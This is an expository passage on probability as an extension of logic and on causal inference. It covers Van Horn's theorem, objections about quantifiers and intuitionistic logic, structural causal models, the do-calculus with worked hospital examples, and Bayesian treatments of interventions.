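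Van Horn replies that Carnap left out a premise. Carnap's preferred function breaks the third requirement, because the first nine tosses share no symbols with the tenth and yet change its plausibility. The function has a connection between tosses built into it, which Van Horn wants the reasoner to state as part of the premise. Carnap reserved the premise for observations and treated facts about meaning as part of the language. Even for a die, he changed one of his basic definitions to avoid listing "exactly one face comes up" as evidence.

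A small version of Van Horn's construction shows how past tosses can change a probability under the counting rule. Suppose a coin is two-tailed, ordinary or two-headed, and each toss lands with either face 1 or face 2 up. On the ordinary coin, face 1 is heads. If the first nine tosses are heads, the coin can't be two-tailed. If it is ordinary, face 1 must have come up nine times and the tenth toss can go either way, so there are two truth assignments, one with heads on the tenth toss. If it is two-headed, either face could have come up on each toss, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assignments, all with heads on the tenth toss. In total, 1,025 of the 1,026 assignments have heads on the tenth toss, a probability of about 99.9%.

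Van Horn's own version replaces the three coins with a list of possible biases, in equal steps from 0 to 1, and gives each toss a set of hidden states. If the bias is 3/10, for example, the toss lands heads in three of its ten hidden states. With 11 possible biases, the probability that the tenth toss lands heads after nine heads is about 95%, and as the steps shrink, it approaches Carnap's 10/11. For ten tosses and 11 biases, the premise takes 1,111 formulas in 121 symbols.

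This answers Carnap's objection, because the bare counting rule allows learning from experience once the premise connects the tosses. But it moves the choice of prior into the premise. If the list of biases went up in equal steps of the square of the bias, the probability of heads on the first toss would be about 2/3 instead of 1/2. Van Horn shows that a suitable premise can approximate any continuous distribution over the biases, but his theorem does not single one out. He agrees with Jaynes that no general rule of induction exists, because different rules express different prior information. However, a person who knows nothing about a coin has no information that favours equal steps of the bias over equal steps of its square.

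Under Van Horn's theorem, probabilities also depend on how much the premise spells out. As with Shafer's two lists for Sirius, adding that life requires a planet lowers the probability of life from 1/2 to 1/3. Adding that life also requires water lowers it to 1/5, and with ten such requirements it is 1 in 1,025, though each is common knowledge. To avoid this, the reasoner must state how common planets and water are, which takes more hidden symbols of the kind used for the coin. Van Horn does not settle whether a reasoner can put everything she knows into propositions, including loose tendencies for things to go together.

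### Compared with Cox's conditions

| | Cox's theorem, Van Horn's 2003 version | Van Horn's 2017 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility values | real numbers | any values with a partial order |
| Rule for "not" | depends only on the plausibility of the proposition | no assumption |
| Rule for "and" | a continuous, strictly increasing function | no assumption |
| Density | assumed | not assumed |
| Background information | any state of information | a formula of propositional logic |
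| What it determines | the rules of probability | the rules and the values |
| Scope | not limited to finite domains | finite domains and finite approximations |

A partial order allows some pairs of values to be incomparable, so Van Horn does not assume at the outset that any two propositions can be ranked. This is relevant to Dubois and Prade's complaint that Cox's axioms exclude two-number theories from the start. When a reader of Van Horn's website, Bayesium Analytics, complained similarly about the use of a single number, Van Horn replied that the new theorem derives it. The theorem's fourth requirement still excludes possibility theory. If someone knows only that exactly one of a, b and c is true, possibility theory treats both "a" and "a or b" as fully possible and not at all certain. It therefore gives them the same pair of values, although "a" implies "a or b" and not the reverse.

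A commenter on Van Horn's forum summary, *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, called the fourth requirement a strong assumption because it gives every logically possible case a probability above zero. Van Horn answered that a reasoner whose information does not exclude a case has no basis for giving it zero probability. This is convincing as long as the premise contains all the reasoner's information. The requirement is also why infinite domains need separate treatment, since a point chosen at random from a line has infinitely many possible positions, which cannot all have the same positive probability.

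For infinite domains, Van Horn follows Jaynes and takes limits of finite problems. For example, suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, and y is less than x². To find the probability that y is also less than (1 − x)², he divides the unit square into a grid and counts cells. The answer approaches 1/4 as the grid gets finer. He says this is not yet a complete method, and that unbounded quantities need a different construction.

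Van Horn replaces the density assumption with a single function for all problems and an unlimited supply of symbols, so a reasoner can always add new propositions to a small problem. Requiring a single function rules out Halpern's counterexample, which assumes a plausibility function made for one domain of twelve possibilities. Van Horn argues that forbidding new symbols would be artificial, since ordinary logic permits them. The earlier objection about a program with a fixed questionnaire still applies.

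### Statements that are neither proved nor refuted

Van Horn reports an objection from the philosopher Mark Colyvan that applies to both theorems. Cox's conditions assume the law of the excluded middle, under which "A or not A" is always true. Van Horn's truth assignments do too, because they make every symbol either true or false.

Intuitionistic logic does not include the law of excluded middle. In its usual interpretation, asserting a statement means claiming a proof of it, and denying a statement means claiming a proof that it leads to a contradiction. No one has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so an intuitionist does not assert "the conjecture is true or it is not". Van Horn's function gives that sentence probability 1.

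Van Horn replies that he set out to extend classical logic, not intuitionistic logic. That limits the theorem's scope but does not refute it. A patient either has an infection or does not, whatever the doctors can prove, so the law of excluded middle does no harm in diagnosis. It matters for a program that uses "true" to mean "proved", because an open conjecture may have neither a proof nor a refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists work from the early 1980s that uses probabilities to interpret intuitionistic logic, so giving up the excluded middle does not require giving up probability altogether.

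### "All" and "some"

David Chapman, who has a doctorate in AI from MIT, makes a broader objection in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, on his website Meaningness. He grants that probability extends propositional logic, and says that people knew this long before Cox. But mathematicians and philosophers usually use "logic" to mean predicate logic, which can describe individuals and the relations between them, and can make general statements using the quantifiers "for every x" and "there is an x".

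Chapman's simplest example is the argument that all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. Propositional logic represents these three statements as unrelated symbols. With the first two as the premise, Van Horn's function gives "Socrates is mortal" a probability of 1/2. To get 1, someone has to add the premise that the first two statements together imply the third, which is the reasoning the machine was supposed to do.

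A harder case is "every vertebrate has exactly one father". In predicate logic, this means that for every vertebrate x, there is a y that is x's father, and any z that is x's father is y. Chapman imagines a DNA test that gives a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is Edward's father, 0.99 that Harold is, and 0.01 that Arthur and Harold are the same animal. He says probability theory cannot determine how these results should change belief in the general statement.

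The rules of probability give part of the answer. The probability that at least one of the three claims "Arthur is a father", "Harold is a father" and "they are different animals" is false is at most 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03, so all three hold with probability at least 0.97. If Edward is a vertebrate, they contradict the general statement, so its probability is at most 0.03. But deriving the contradiction requires predicate logic. A reasoner limited to propositional logic would represent the four statements as unrelated symbols and could draw no conclusion.

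*Probability Does Extend Logic*, a reply to Chapman, argues that he leaves out the background information that fixes what each symbol means, such as whether a die has six sides. Including that information helps with ambiguous symbols but does not supply quantifiers. In his own reply, *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?*, posted in July 2017, Van Horn agreed that probability does not extend predicate logic and said he had thought this too obvious to mention.

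For a finite list of individuals, quantifiers are only abbreviations. "Every raven is black" becomes "raven 1 is black and raven 2 is black", and so on, while "some raven is black" becomes a long "or". Van Horn's paper uses this translation on Carnap's finite languages. It makes the sentence about fathers expressible, but a thousand animals require a million symbols for who is the father of whom. The translation also assumes that different names refer to different individuals, so uncertainty about whether Arthur is Harold has to be represented some other way.

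Van Horn recalled in the forum discussion that when the list has no final item, general statements end up with probability zero in Carnap's system. After nine black ravens, Carnap's preferred function gives 10/11 to the next one being black, but only about 10% to the first hundred all being black and about 1 in 100,000 to the first million. With the three-coin premise, by contrast, the probability that the coin is two-headed after nine heads is 512/513, so the probability that it will always land heads is at least 512/513. A reasoner can therefore come to believe a general law, but only if the law was among the hypotheses from the start.

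In *Objective Bayesianism with predicate languages*, Williamson (2008) argues that an objective Bayesian choosing a prior for a predicate language should pick the function closest to one based on observed frequencies, among those that fit the background knowledge. This frequency-based function generalises the λ = 0 member of Carnap's family, which sets the probability of a future outcome equal to its observed frequency.

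### Probability logics with quantifiers

Logicians have also built languages with both quantifiers and probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two kinds of statement these languages can express. "More than 75% of all birds fly" is about the chance that a randomly chosen bird flies. "The probability that Tweety flies is greater than 0.9" is about one particular bird, and the probability is taken over possible states of the world.

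A vase of nine marbles illustrates the difference. Four are black, four are white, and the ninth is of unknown colour, equally likely to be black or white. The probability that the ninth marble is black is 1/2. The probability that a marble picked at random is black is either 5/9 or 4/9, depending on the ninth marble's colour. A logic that combines both kinds of probability can state that there is a 1/2 probability that 5/9 of the marbles are black.

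This gives a clear meaning to at least one reading of a sentence that puzzled Chapman, which says it is 0.8 probable that any snark has a 0.4 probability of being a boojum. On that reading, 0.4 is a proportion of snarks and 0.8 is a degree of belief about that proportion. Chapman is right, however, that no logic combines probability with predicate logic without loss. In ordinary predicate logic, a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid inference, although it may run forever on an invalid one. Martín Abadi and Halpern showed in 1994 that probability logics with quantifiers generally lack even this guarantee.

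### What a machine needs for general rules

Holmes's Bayesian network describes one house, one alarm and two neighbours. A security company with a thousand customers would need a thousand copies, and the rule that every alarm of this type responds to earthquakes would exist only in the program that makes the copies. Chapman observes that Bayesian networks formally contain only specific conditional probabilities, and that people use the networks as generalisations by applying them intelligently. A machine that has to reason in general terms must be able to do this itself.

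One design keeps the general rules in predicate logic, writes out their instances for the individuals at hand, and calculates with probabilities over those instances. Van Horn's theorem supports the calculation if the list of individuals is finite and the premise is complete. The theorem does not help in choosing the rules, and the machine cannot determine by logic alone when a new object belongs on the list. The number of combinations also becomes a problem again, even with a short list. One of the forum commenters suggested a prior over all the possible states of ten ravens and ten crows, each black or white, which already number more than a million.

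A test of coherence has to cover general rules as well. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.9 to "every valve of this type is safe" and 0.7 to "valve 12 is safe", and is certain that valve 12 is of this type. These probabilities are incoherent because the rule and the valve's type together imply that valve 12 is safe, which should therefore have a probability of at least 0.9. A test that only checked whether the probabilities of each statement and its denial add up to 1 could miss this fault.

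## 1988 to 2022: structural causal models

The rules that Cox and Van Horn derived let a reasoner work out how likely recovery is for a patient who took a drug, but not what effect the drug had. The Bayesian networks of 1988 have the same limit, because their arrows need not represent causes. Pearl then turned to diagrams whose arrows do represent causes. Economists, beginning with Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, had already treated an intervention as a change to one equation in a system. Pearl credited his own version to a 1991 lecture in Uppsala by the philosopher Peter Spirtes, who showed a slide of how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable.

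Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) set out the formal definition of a structural causal model in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The model has background variables, whose values come from outside it, and a probability distribution over them. The model explains its other variables, each with a function that computes the variable's value from its direct causes and from background variables. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from each explained variable to those whose functions use it. The functions work in one direction only. If recovery depends on treatment, changing the treatment can change whether a patient recovers, but curing her some other way does not change the treatment she had.

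### A treatment that looks harmful

S is 1 for a severe case and 0 for a mild one, T is 1 for a treated patient, and R is 1 for a patient who recovers. The background variables U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. They stand for everything else that affects severity, the doctor's choice and recovery.

S = 1 if U₁ < 0.5

T = 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6 S

R = 1 if U₃ < 0.8 + 0.1 T − 0.5 S

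Half the patients are severe cases, and doctors treat 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones. The chance of recovery is 0.8 without treatment and 0.9 with it for a mild case, and 0.3 and 0.4 for a severe one. Among 1,000 patients, the expected numbers are:

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| Severe | 400 | 160 | 100 | 30 |
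| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, although treatment raises every patient's chance of recovery. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Here it arises because severity is a confounder, meaning that it affects both treatment and outcome.

The intervention do(T = 1) replaces the equation for T with T = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Half the patients are still severe, so 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% recover. Under do(T = 0), 55% recover.

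The same step works on probabilities. Without an intervention, any combination of values has the probability P(s) × P(t | s) × P(r | t, s), as in a Bayesian network. An intervention on treatment removes the factor P(t | s), because the doctor's usual reasons no longer matter. Adding up over the values of severity gives the adjustment formula:

P(r | do(t)) = Σₛ P(r | t, s) × P(s)

For patients who merely happened to have treatment t, the corresponding formula is

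P(r | t) = Σₛ P(r | t, s) × P(s | t)

Only the weights differ, since severe cases make up half of all patients but 80% of the treated ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) traces a definition of "cause" based on the average with whole-population weights to the philosopher John Dupré in 1984. A randomised trial makes the same comparison, since random allocation should give both groups the same mix of severe and mild cases.

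### The same data with one arrow reversed

Now suppose that doctors allocated the treatment by tossing a coin, and that the hospital recorded severity a week later, after the treatment had made many patients worse. The equation for R stays the same, and the other two become:

T = 1 if U₁ < 0.5

S = 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6 T

Every number in the table stays the same, but now only the coin influences who gets the treatment. The treated and untreated groups are therefore comparable without adjustment, and the intervention answers are 50% with treatment and 70% without. The effect of treatment changes from a gain of 10 percentage points to a loss of 20. Treated patients still do better within each severity group, but treatment makes a severe illness four times as likely.

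Adjusting for severity would now be a mistake, because the treatment does its damage through severity and the adjustment would hide that effect. Adjusting for tar would likewise make smoking look harmless if smoking caused lung cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, because smokers and non-smokers with equal amounts of tar would then have the same risk.

An analyst could not tell from a million such records which model is right. They would also need to know whether the hospital's doctors saw the severity before they chose the treatment or recorded it afterwards.

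### What would have happened

A counterfactual concerns one particular case, such as whether a severe patient in the first model who went untreated and did not recover would have recovered with treatment. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) describes three steps for answering such a question. In abduction, the reasoner uses what happened to learn about the background. Since the patient did not recover, U₃ is at least 0.3, and all values from 0.3 to 1 are equally likely. In action, the reasoner sets T to 1. In prediction, the reasoner runs the equations again. A treated severe patient recovers if U₃ is below 0.4, so the probability that treatment would have saved her is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%.

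This answer depends on the exact form of the recovery function. Suppose untreated patients follow the same rule as before, but treated patients recover if U₃ > 0.1 + 0.5 S. All the recovery rates above stay the same, under observation and under intervention, but the answer for this patient becomes 0.4/0.7, or 57%. The treatment harms no one in the original model, whereas in the altered one 30% of severe patients recover only without it and 40% recover only with it. No trial can distinguish the two models, because no patient can be both treated and untreated.

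Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels accordingly:

| Level | Question in the first model | Notation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How often do treated patients recover? | P(R = 1 \| T = 1) | 50% |
| Doing | How many would recover if doctors treated everyone? | P(R = 1 \| do(T = 1)) | 65% |
| Imagining | Would this severe, untreated patient have recovered with treatment? | P(R₁ = 1 \| S = 1, T = 0, R = 0) | 14% |

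R₁ is the value that R would have had under treatment. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the classification, explains that randomised trials can answer questions about doing. A causal Bayesian network, which has a causal graph and probabilities but no functions, can also answer them. Answering counterfactual questions requires the functions, or at least some of their properties.

Questions about doing and imagining can lead to different judgements of the same doctors. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease, resistance usually brings high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give a drug to people with high blood pressure. The drug saves resistant patients and kills the rest. It looks beneficial because 74% of those who take it survive, against 32% of the others. But it is harmful on average, since only 25% would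 survive if everyone took it and 40% would if nobody did. Yet only 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, and 89% of the untreated patients who lived would have died with it. The doctors are choosing well, and about 44% of all patients survive under their choices.

### The rules of the do-calculus

The adjustment formula works only if someone has recorded the confounder. In 1995 Pearl published the do-calculus, three more general rules for turning a probability that contains do into one that an analyst can estimate from the available data.

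The rules depend on d-separation, a way of reading independence from a graph. A path between two variables is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. A variable on the path is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it, as the alarm is in burglary → alarm ← earthquake. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything it affects. Burglary and earthquake are therefore independent until Holmes learns something about the alarm. If a set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set.

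For a causal graph G, let G_X̅ be G without the arrows into X, and let G_X̅Z̲ be G without the arrows into X or out of Z. X, Y, Z and W can each be a group of variables, and X and W can be empty.

- Rule 1, dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in G_X̅. Observing Z makes no difference to Y.
- Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in G_X̅Z̲. Setting Z has the same effect on the probability of Y as finding Z at that value, since only the effects of Z connect the two.
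- Rule 3, dropping an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in G_X̅ without the arrows into those members of Z that have no effect on W there. Setting Z makes no difference to Y.

The adjustment formula follows in a few lines. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(r | do(t)) = Σₛ P(r | do(t), s) × P(s | do(t))

Rule 3 turns P(s | do(t)) into P(s), because once the arrow into T is removed, the only path between treatment and severity runs through recovery, a collider that blocks it. Rule 2 turns P(r | do(t), s) into P(r | t, s), because once the arrow out of T is removed, the only path left between treatment and recovery is T ← S → R, and S blocks it. In the model with the coin toss, Rule 2 gives P(r | do(t)) = P(r | t) directly.

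Yin and Zhang (2022) show in *Markov Categories, Causal Theories, and the Do-calculus* that a simpler version of the do-calculus, without W, is equally strong when combined with the rules of probability. Rule 1 follows from the other two. They regard the simplified Rules 2 and 3 as the purely causal part of the calculus.

If the hospital never recorded severity, no rule can recover the effect from the data. An analyst who sees only 50% and 70% cannot tell whether a hidden confounder makes the true figures 65% and 55% or has no influence. The effect is not identifiable, which means that two models with the same graph and the same data can imply different effects.

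A causal question can sometimes be answered even with a hidden confounder. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only through tar, and that an unmeasured gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. Half the population smokes, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. Cancer rates are 5% for non-smokers without tar, 10% for non-smokers with tar, 15% for smokers without tar and 20% for smokers with tar. Overall, 19.5% of smokers and 5.5% of non-smokers develop cancer.

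The gene affects tar only through smoking, so the link from smoking to tar is unconfounded. The link from tar to cancer is confounded, but adjusting for smoking blocks the path through the gene and gives cancer rates of 15% with tar and 10% without. If everyone smoked, 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 10% = 14.5% would develop cancer, and if nobody did, 10.5%. Smoking therefore adds 4 points, and the gene accounts for the rest of the 14-point gap. This calculation doesn't require measuring the gene, but it does assume that smoking affects cancer only through tar and that the gene has no direct influence on tar.

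### Completeness

A calculus is complete if it can derive every answer that the graph and the data determine. In 2006 two pairs of researchers proved that the do-calculus is complete when the data are passive observations. Huang and Valtorta, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, showed that the three rules can reproduce the steps of an algorithm that finds a formula for every identifiable effect. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl reached the same result with their own algorithm. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, which they also published in 2006, extended the result to effects within a subgroup, such as patients with a particular test result. Shpitser and Pearl (2008) addressed counterfactual questions in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*.

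Because these algorithms are complete, a program that runs one and finds no formula can report that the question cannot be answered without new data or new assumptions.

The completeness of do-calculus does not extend to every combination of data sets. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, formally defined completeness, confirmed the earlier proofs and found a counterexample that combines three partial data sets. In it, a hidden factor affects A and B, A affects C, and B affects D. One data set records A with B, another A with D, and a third B with C. Together they determine how C and D vary together, although no data set contains both. In the simplest case, the correlation between C and D is the correlation between A and D times the correlation between B and C, divided by the correlation between A and B. This fraction is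 undefined when A and B are independent, and Kivva and colleagues prove that no formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division covers every case. The rules of do-calculus produce only formulas of that kind. For yes-or-no variables the gap is narrow, because C and D are independent whenever A and B are.

### Axioms for counterfactuals

The do-calculus is a set of rules for probabilities. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Causal Counterfactuals* (1998), David Galles and Pearl looked for the laws of counterfactuals themselves, with the background variables held fixed so that every counterfactual has one definite answer. They found three main properties:

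- Effectiveness: if someone sets X to x, then X is x.
- Composition: if setting X to x would make W equal to w, then setting W to w as well changes nothing further. If a patient would get the treatment anyway once her illness became severe, ordering it for her at that point makes no difference.
- Reversibility: if setting W to w makes Y equal to y, and setting Y to y makes W equal to w, then Y equals y without either intervention. This matters only for models with feedback, because composition already implies it for the others.

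Halpern's counterexample with twelve possibilities had exposed the gap in Cox's theorem. In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000), he proved that axioms of this kind are complete for models without feedback and for models with feedback whose equations always have exactly one solution. Models whose equations can have no solution, or more than one, need a richer language.

These theorems are the closest causal counterpart to Cox's. Any set of counterfactual claims consistent with the axioms is true in some structural causal model, so a reasoner who obeys the axioms reasons as if using such a model. The argument for obeying the axioms is weaker than Cox's, because Cox looked for conditions that people would accept by common sense and derived probability from them, whereas Galles and Pearl started from structural models and worked out their properties. Someone who doubts that there is a definite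 fact about whether an untreated patient would have recovered with treatment can reject the axioms without contradicting herself.

*Causality (2018)* instead follows Savage and derives beliefs about interventions from axioms on preferences. It also proves that two of the rules, exchanging an action for an observation and dropping an action, are complete for Pearl's way of calculating interventions and for no other.

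### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the three levels are distinct for almost every structural causal model, meaning that the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the level above. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth probability distribution over all models has probability zero of being an exception.

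Without knowledge of the causal graph, the observational data on treatment do not determine the recovery rate under an intervention. In the table, 25% of all patients took the treatment and recovered, and 25% took it and did not recover. The other half went untreated, and nobody knows how they would have fared with treatment. If all of them would have recovered, the recovery rate under do(T = 1) is 75%, and if none would have, it is 25%. Under do(T = 0), the range is 35% to 85%. Each range is as wide as the share of patients who did not get that option, so a larger sample with the same proportions does not narrow it. Since every patient gets only one option, at least one range always has some width.

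The exceptions arise between the levels of doing and imagining. If a trial shows that everyone recovers with a drug and nobody recovers without it, it is certain what would have happened to any patient under the other treatment. If the chance of recovery is strictly between 0 and 1 in both groups, this becomes uncertain, as the two answers of 14% and 57% showed.

In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved a version of the theorem that does not depend on a measure. They showed that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only for a "meager" (topologically negligible) set of models.

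Neither theorem rules out learning about causes. A randomised trial supplies data about the effects of interventions, and a causal graph lets a reasoner combine observations with partial knowledge of the mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues note that scientists in parts of physics and molecular biology may know the mechanisms well enough to calculate any causal answer directly. The theorems apply to a reasoner who has only lower-level data, no matter how much data it has or how fast it computes.

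### Where the graph comes from

Bareinboim (2025) describes an inference engine that takes a question, data, and a model encoding assumptions about the mechanisms. Someone has to supply the model, but data can help narrow the choice, because different graphs can imply different patterns of independence. If X and Z are independent but become dependent once Y is known, and there are no hidden common causes, then X → Y ← Z is the only way of connecting X to Z through Y that fits. If X and Z are dependent but become independent once Y is known, X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z fit equally well.

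In the hospital's table, every pair of variables is dependent, whether or not the third is known. The table therefore fits all six graphs that link every pair of severity, treatment and recovery without a loop, and cannot show which is correct. Pearl proved in 1988 that the probabilities and the time order together determine the graph if causes come before their effects, every combination of values has positive probability, the graph has no unnecessary arrows and there are no hidden common causes. A hospital can check the order of events from its records, but not whether something unrecorded influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

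Programs that search for graphs usually also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the structure of the graph makes them so. This assumption fails when two influences cancel exactly. If doctors treated 40% of the mild cases and 60% of the severe ones, 60% of both treated and untreated patients would recover, and treatment would look unrelated to recovery. A program that assumes faithfulness would conclude that treatment and recovery are separate causes of severity. Influences can also cancel in biology, where a gene may code for a protein while suppressing another gene that codes for the same protein. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that violations of faithfulness are widespread.

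The variables must also be defined precisely enough. "Severe" might cover both patients on an ordinary ward and patients in intensive care. If doctors give the treatment mainly to those in intensive care, adjusting for a two-valued severity variable leaves some confounding. It may also be unclear what setting a variable means. A diet and a drug might bring a patient's total cholesterol to the same level but leave her with different amounts of each type, and so a different risk of heart disease. *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a review on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, raises a related doubt about whether the do operator makes sense as a general construct.

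Most of the theory also assumes that the graph has no loops. Severity influences treatment and treatment influences later severity, so a model of a long illness needs separate variables for each day. Without them, the equations may have no solution. For example, suppose doctors treat every severe case and no mild ones, and a case is mild if treated and severe if not. Then a severe case would be treated and therefore mild, and a mild case would be untreated and therefore severe.

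### Potential outcomes and Pearl's reply

Many statisticians and economists use a different framework, which dates to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with treatment and one without, and the effect of treatment is the difference between them. Since nobody can observe both, researchers estimate the average difference over a group. In the hospital example, they would assume that, among patients of equal severity, the potential outcomes are independent of who got the treatment. The adjustment formula then follows without a graph.

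The economist Guido Imbens argued in a 2020 review that the potential outcomes framework suits applied work in economics better than causal graphs do, partly because some useful assumptions are hard to express in a graph. One example is the assumption that a treatment moves everyone in the same direction. The two models of recovery support this point, since they have the same graph even though treatment harms 30% of severe patients in one and nobody in the other.

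Pearl's main reply is that few people can judge directly whether potential outcomes are independent of treatment given severity. Doctors can say whether they consider severity, or anything else that affects recovery, when they prescribe, and an analyst can then read the independence from the graph. Pearl also argued that structural causal models and the potential-outcomes framework are logically equivalent. In a structural causal model, a potential outcome is the solution of the equations after an intervention, so it is derived rather than taken as a starting point.

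The two sides have also disagreed about practical advice. Rubin recommended making treated and untreated patients comparable on every recorded characteristic that precedes treatment. Pearl answered that this can create bias. Suppose that anxious patients are more likely to ask for a treatment and to attend check-ups, and that frail patients are also more likely to attend check-ups but less likely to recover. Anxiety and frailty are independent, and the hospital records only attendance. Comparing all treated with all untreated patients gives the right answer. But among those who attended, patients who are not anxious are more likely to be frail, so the untreated group is frailer and the treatment looks better than it is. Defenders of Rubin's advice reply that such structures are uncommon and the bias usually small. Settling a particular case requires knowing what influenced attendance. Wang,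 Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, compare potential outcomes, structural equations and graphs, starting from the premise that learning the consequences of interventions takes assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations.

Dawid, who proved the theorem about the self-assured forecaster, made a more radical objection in 2000. He rejected reasoning that depends on how a patient's two potential outcomes are related, because no experiment can reveal that relationship. A doctor choosing a treatment for a severe patient needs only the chances of recovery, 0.4 with treatment and 0.3 without, which are the same in both models. But a court deciding whether a particular patient failed to recover because she was not treated does need to know how the outcomes are related. Trials can establish only that the probability that treatment would have saved her is between 14% and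 57%.

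## 2001 to 2026: whether causal inference needs more than probability

Pearl's *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian* (2001) argued that reasoning about causes requires more than the rules of probability. Those rules might seem sufficient, because Cox's conditions apply to any proposition and "this patient would recover if her doctor treated her" has the form of one. Pearl had become a Bayesian in 1971 after reading Savage, convinced that people should use what they already know, that probability is a natural language for it, and that enough observations correct errors in a prior. Thirty years later he still believed in using prior knowledge, but he doubted that probability was the right language for it and had concluded that no number of observations would correct some errors in a prior.

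Pearl had in mind facts such as "mud does not cause rain" and "symptoms do not cause disease". Probability theory can express that mud and rain tend to occur together, but the same probabilities could hold if mud caused rain. Pearl compared a probability distribution to an exact description of a solid object, which lets us work out how the object looks from any angle but not how it will deform when squeezed.

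Pearl called a concept statistical if it can be defined from the distribution of the observed variables, which includes correlation but not confounding. On that definition, his claim that causal inference needs more than statistical concepts is close to a tautology, as he acknowledged. The causal hierarchy theorem later made the claim exact. Pearl also conceded that a causal graph can be translated into ordinary probability statements about hypothetical variables. For example, "symptoms do not cause disease" becomes the statement that disease is as probable had the symptoms been absent as had they been present. But he objected that people judge such statements less reliably than they judge mechanisms.

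### One model of two systems

Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, carried out a translation of this kind. Their method puts the observed system and the system after an intervention into a single probability model. For the hospital where doctors mostly treat severe cases, it has four steps:

1. Draw the causal graph for the patients in the records.
2. Give each variable unknown parameters for its probabilities given its direct causes. Here these are the share of severe cases, the treatment rates for mild and severe cases, and the four recovery rates.
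3. Draw a second copy of the graph for a new patient whose treatment someone sets from outside, without the arrow from severity to treatment.
4. Use the same parameters in both copies, except for the treatment rates.

The reasoner then puts a prior on the parameters, updates it on the records by Bayes' rule and predicts the new patient's recovery. With uniform priors, each predicted rate is (r + 1)/(n + 2), the rain forecaster's formula. From the hospital's counts for 1,000 patients, the predicted chance of recovery is 0.5 × 91/102 + 0.5 × 161/402, or 64.6%, with treatment and 55.1% without it. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, the figures are 65.0% and 55.0%, the same as those calculated with the do operator.

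In the rival model, doctors toss a coin and the treatment affects severity. The observed half of the joint model is equivalent to the one above, because the probability of "severe and treated" is the same product whichever factor comes first. But now the rate that carries over to the new patient is that of severe illness given treatment. The results, for a large number of records, depend on what carries over:

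| Rates that carry over to the new patient | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severity; recovery given severity and treatment | 65% | 55% |
| Severity given treatment; recovery given severity and treatment | 50% | 70% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

The last row contains only the uniform prior, because the records share no parameters with the patient and so give no information about them. The causal assumption is therefore made in step 4, the choice of what stays the same when someone intervenes. All the calculation after that follows from Bayes' rule, but the choice itself does not, and records of ordinary practice cannot test it.

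Some priors also keep their influence however much data arrives. Suppose the hospital never recorded severity. The reasoner then needs a rate that the records don't contain, the share q of the 500 untreated patients who would have recovered with treatment. Since 25% of all patients took the treatment and recovered, 25% + q/2 would recover if everyone took it. In the model where severity comes first, q is 80%, which gives 65%. A reasoner who spreads her prior evenly over q expects 50%. By the same reasoning, she expects 60% if nobody takes the treatment, so she advises against a treatment that raises every patient's chance of recovery. A million more records in the same proportions would not change her estimates.

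Lattimore and Rohde accept that the prior stays influential in such cases and warn that choosing it takes great care. Their shorter paper, *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019), lists the Bayesian's ability to still obtain useful bounds as a possible advantage. They also describe a single joint model as more cumbersome and say it takes more computation. A hidden confounder adds an unknown value for every patient. For problems like smoking, tar and the unmeasured gene, they had to rewrite the model in terms of a few quantities that the data determine, a solution that researchers had first found through the do-calculus.

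### Regimes instead of counterfactuals

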